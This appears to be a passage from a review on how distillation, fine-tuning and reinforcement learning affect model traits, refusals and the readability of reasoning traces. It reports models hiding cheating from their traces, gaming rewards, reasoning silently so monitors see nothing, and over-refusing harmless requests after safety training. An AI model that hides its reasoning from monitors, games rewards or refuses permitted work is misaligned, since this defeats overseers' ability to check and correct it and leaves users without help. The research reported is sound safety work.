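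Sharing a base model helps transfer a lot but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models, which come in versions that differ in their starting parameters or the order of their pretraining data. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, where the controls had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

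| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer (%) | Median rise in those runs (points) | Largest rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

When the teacher and student were unrelated models, the student usually became only very slightly more likely to name the teacher's animal. The increase still occurred more often than chance would explain, and it was large in a few runs.

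Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation, even though the student writes the text itself. The preference passed to the student even when the researchers removed any text that mentioned the animal, and it did so more consistently and with less training than through lists of numbers. A few hundred different texts produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000. This happened partly because the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even where the student had not written them. When the experiment used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

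The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. Transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they updated all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when the prompt began with the same sentence as in training, but in only 13% without that sentence. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer after updating all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so the effect is not purely an artifact of LoRA.

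### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

The AI company CTGT tested whether a real teacher's political censorship passes to a student trained on an unrelated subject. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to financial reasoning problems. They compared the models on 152 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question was about a subject sensitive in China, and the other was about a similar event elsewhere. One pair matched the Tiananmen crackdown with the one in Gwangju, South Korea. Four American models scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

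On the 76 pairs about core political subjects, DeepSeek's model scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese subject than on its match. The gap was −1.4 points for the student and +0.4 for GPT-OSS-120B without the training, so the student showed no sign of having picked up the censorship.

This result is compatible with subliminal learning. DeepSeek's model and GPT-OSS-120B have different base models, and transfer between different families is usually weak. The training examples were also about finance, so the teacher had few political subjects to avoid openly. A test with 76 pairs could have missed a very small effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for a single trait can miss the one the student acquired. CTGT's study, which also promotes the company's own finance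 models, is good evidence that a developer can distill a narrow skill without copying a teacher's censorship. It is weaker evidence about traces on history or politics.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-120B without DeepSeek's model, by giving it hints about its own mistakes and fine-tuning it on its corrected work. This version did equally well on financial reasoning. Self-distillation avoids an outside teacher's habits, but the student shares a base model with its teacher, and hidden traits pass most easily in that case. The same applies to DeepSeek-R1, whose large training set came mostly from an earlier version of the model. If such a version has learned a bad habit from a flawed reward, its correct solutions might pass the habit on, though this is an extrapolation from small models with artificial preferences. Using a model's own traces is therefore not automatically the safer choice.

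### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo some of this. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning seven chat models on harmless datasets, with three runs for each pairing of model and dataset. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, typically raising compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points. Datasets for specific tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was GSM8K, which raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

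Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in both models they trained on it, though less than training on openly harmful examples did. The two studies used different models and settings. Chance also matters a lot, since repeated runs with the same model and data in the first study could differ by up to 26 points. Training on worked mathematics solutions therefore sometimes weakens refusals, so a developer has to test each resulting model.

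GSM8K's solutions are short, but *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason at length. It compared four Qwen3 models with their thinking mode off and on. The table shows the percentage of final answers that gave substantive help with a harmful request, as judged by another model.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
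|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so the increase comes from reasoning before the answer. This comparison does not show how training the models to reason affected their refusals. The closest evidence comes from OLMo 3, whose developers made a chat version and a reasoning version from one base model. On the SORRY-Bench test, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, the chat version to 3.9% and the reasoning version to 7.6%. The developers trained the two versions on different data, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the difference to reasoning.

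They also tested OLMo 3 models trained with RL directly from the base model, as R1-Zero was. The one trained on mathematics gave unsafe answers to 35.1% of the requests, not much better than the base model. The rate was only 10.3% for the one trained to follow instructions, but 55.7% for one trained on general requests, which was worse than the base model. These models differ in their data as well as their rewards, but the mathematics result is unsurprising, because a model graded against a mathematics answer key is never rewarded for refusing. A developer who skips supervised examples has to teach safe behavior some other way, such as with the safety reward model that DeepSeek used for R1.

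Reasoning traces also create their own risk, because a model can work out harmful instructions in its trace and then refuse in its answer. Anyone running an open model can read the trace, so Latif and colleagues judge both the trace and the answer.

### Teaching safe conduct through traces

Developers can also use traces to teach a model when to refuse. In 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. It works roughly as follows:

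1. A model receives a request together with the relevant parts of the policy. It writes a trace about how the policy applies, then an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores these examples, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the traces and answers. The model now has to recall what the policy requires.
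4. In a round of RL, a judge model with the policy scores new answers. It does not see the traces, so the model has no incentive to make them look good.

For example, if a user asks how to pick a lock, such a model might recall that the policy allows general information but forbids help with a burglary, and then consider which of these the user wants.

The first three steps are a form of self-distillation, with the policy as the extra information. People write the policy but not the traces. The supervisor has to know what good conduct is, rather than how to solve harder problems than the student can. OpenAI reported that the method made its reasoning models harder to trick into giving harmful help and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

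Later researchers built small sets of safety traces for open models, often relying again on a stronger model to write them. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments with safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 and shorter safety traces from GPT-4o. Another dataset, STAR-1, contains 1,000 selected examples of safety reasoning. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 that was also trained on STAR-1 refused every harmful request that was stated outright. But it refused 36.4% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, up from 1.6% before the STAR-1 training. A second method, SafePath, raised that rate to 41.2%. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't necessarily hold for small models trained on a thousand examples.

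Safety training can also work without example traces, using a much stronger model to judge the trained model's own traces. Latif and colleagues repaired a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model this way with only 30 training prompts. At each step, they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, had Claude Opus 4.8 score the copies' traces and answers, and moved the parameters toward the copies that scored well. The prompts included safety instructions during training but not during testing. The trained model gave fewer unsafe responses and kept most of its mathematical ability. But Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the final test, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

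### Keeping the reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that traces in human language give developers an unusual opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that this opportunity may be fragile. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the trace and raises an alarm if, for example, a programming model writes that it will fake a test result. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that can read traces outperform those that see only a model's actions, and that longer traces are typically easier to monitor.

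Traces that a model develops through RL alone can be hard to read. R1-Zero's traces mixed languages, which DeepSeek curbed in R1 with a language reward that slightly reduced accuracy. According to Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that works with OpenAI and other developers, found that words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" became far more common in models' traces as training went on. Schoen estimated that these words had roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and attributes this to the lack of any training reward for standard English in traces. Supervised examples, such as the rewritten traces R1 was first trained on, at least start a model off with ordinary language.

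Rewarding the content of the traces can make them less honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety document on a small training run in which the reward affected the trace as well as the answer. Words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the trace, mentions of cheating stayed about the same. DeepSeek's language reward carries less of this risk because it depends on which language the trace is written in, not on its content.

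Training can weaken monitoring even when no reward is applied to the trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this stage by stage with two indirect measures. One is how well a model solves problems without writing a trace, since a model that can do so may leave a monitor nothing to read. The other is controllability, or how well the model follows instructions about what to put in its trace, such as leaving out a certain subject, since a model that can do this could also leave out a harmful plan.

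| Stage or choice | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that makes the model better at predicting text | Better reasoning without a trace |
| Some changes to the model's architecture | Better reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase control over the trace |

The last two rows apply to a developer's two main options, because distillation and self-training use text written by models and training on right answers uses RL. Neither option, then, clearly protects monitoring. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

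Earlier evidence suggested instead that RL reduces models' control over their reasoning traces. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little such control, and that it decreased with further post-training. The Decoder, covering the same study, reported that RLVR reduced it by more than a factor of ten. The March results on training came from open models, and the November report says only that RL can increase control, so the effect probably depends on the model and the kind of RL.

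Tests of the newest models support the concern. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

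Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to make their traces more informative about their outputs. The method needs no teacher or labeled examples, and it restored most or all of the monitorability in three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately degraded. Unlike the reward in Google's run, the reward used here favors a close connection between the trace and what the model does.

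### Supervising the process or the outcome

These findings bear on an older argument about whether to supervise the process an AI system follows or only the outcome. Training on worked solutions is closer to supervising the process, because the examples show which steps to take, while RLVR supervises the outcome.

Supporters of process supervision argue that any measure of outcomes is only a stand-in for what people want. A capable enough system may find it easier to score well on the measure without doing the job, as when Shafayat and colleagues' model earned full rewards by giving the same answer to every question. For long projects, such as advising on a policy, the outcome may also come too late to be useful in training. Supporters propose dividing such work into short steps that make sense separately. To review the evidence on a medicine, for example, a system could search for trials,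 judge the quality of each and then combine the results. People can demonstrate and check each step even if none of them could manage the whole review, and they can trust the conclusion because the steps were sound.

One reply is that somebody has to know the right steps. The DeepSeek researchers raise this objection to human traces, and it is strongest at the frontier, where no person can demonstrate a solution. Dividing up the work doesn't help if the difficult part is a single idea, such as the starting line in the olympiad problem that Xiang and colleagues discuss. Critics also expect competition to favor training on outcomes, since training a whole system for a result usually improves that result more than perfecting each part separately.

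Another reply is that a written trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Puduppully and colleagues' models often gave correct answers after invalid traces. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics without writing anything down could find an answer some other way and then attach a plausible derivation to it. A supervisor who approved that derivation would not have checked how the model found the answer.

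The evidence on ability favors rewarding outcomes wherever a program can check them. But some student models have outperformed their teachers, so a teacher's examples don't necessarily limit a student's ability.

The safety evidence supports training a model on examples of good reasoning, but not rewarding it for reasoning that looks good. Deliberative alignment follows this approach by training on selected traces and then hiding the model's reasoning from the judge. Google's run is the clearest evidence against rewarding reasoning for how it looks, although it was a single small run.

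The original proposal for process supervision was to build systems from separate parts whose work people can check. None of this refutes it, because the experiments described here each train a single model, whose written steps are not separate parts in that sense. The proposal is most attractive for work without an answer key, where RLVR is hardest to use, but someone still has to be able to judge each step.
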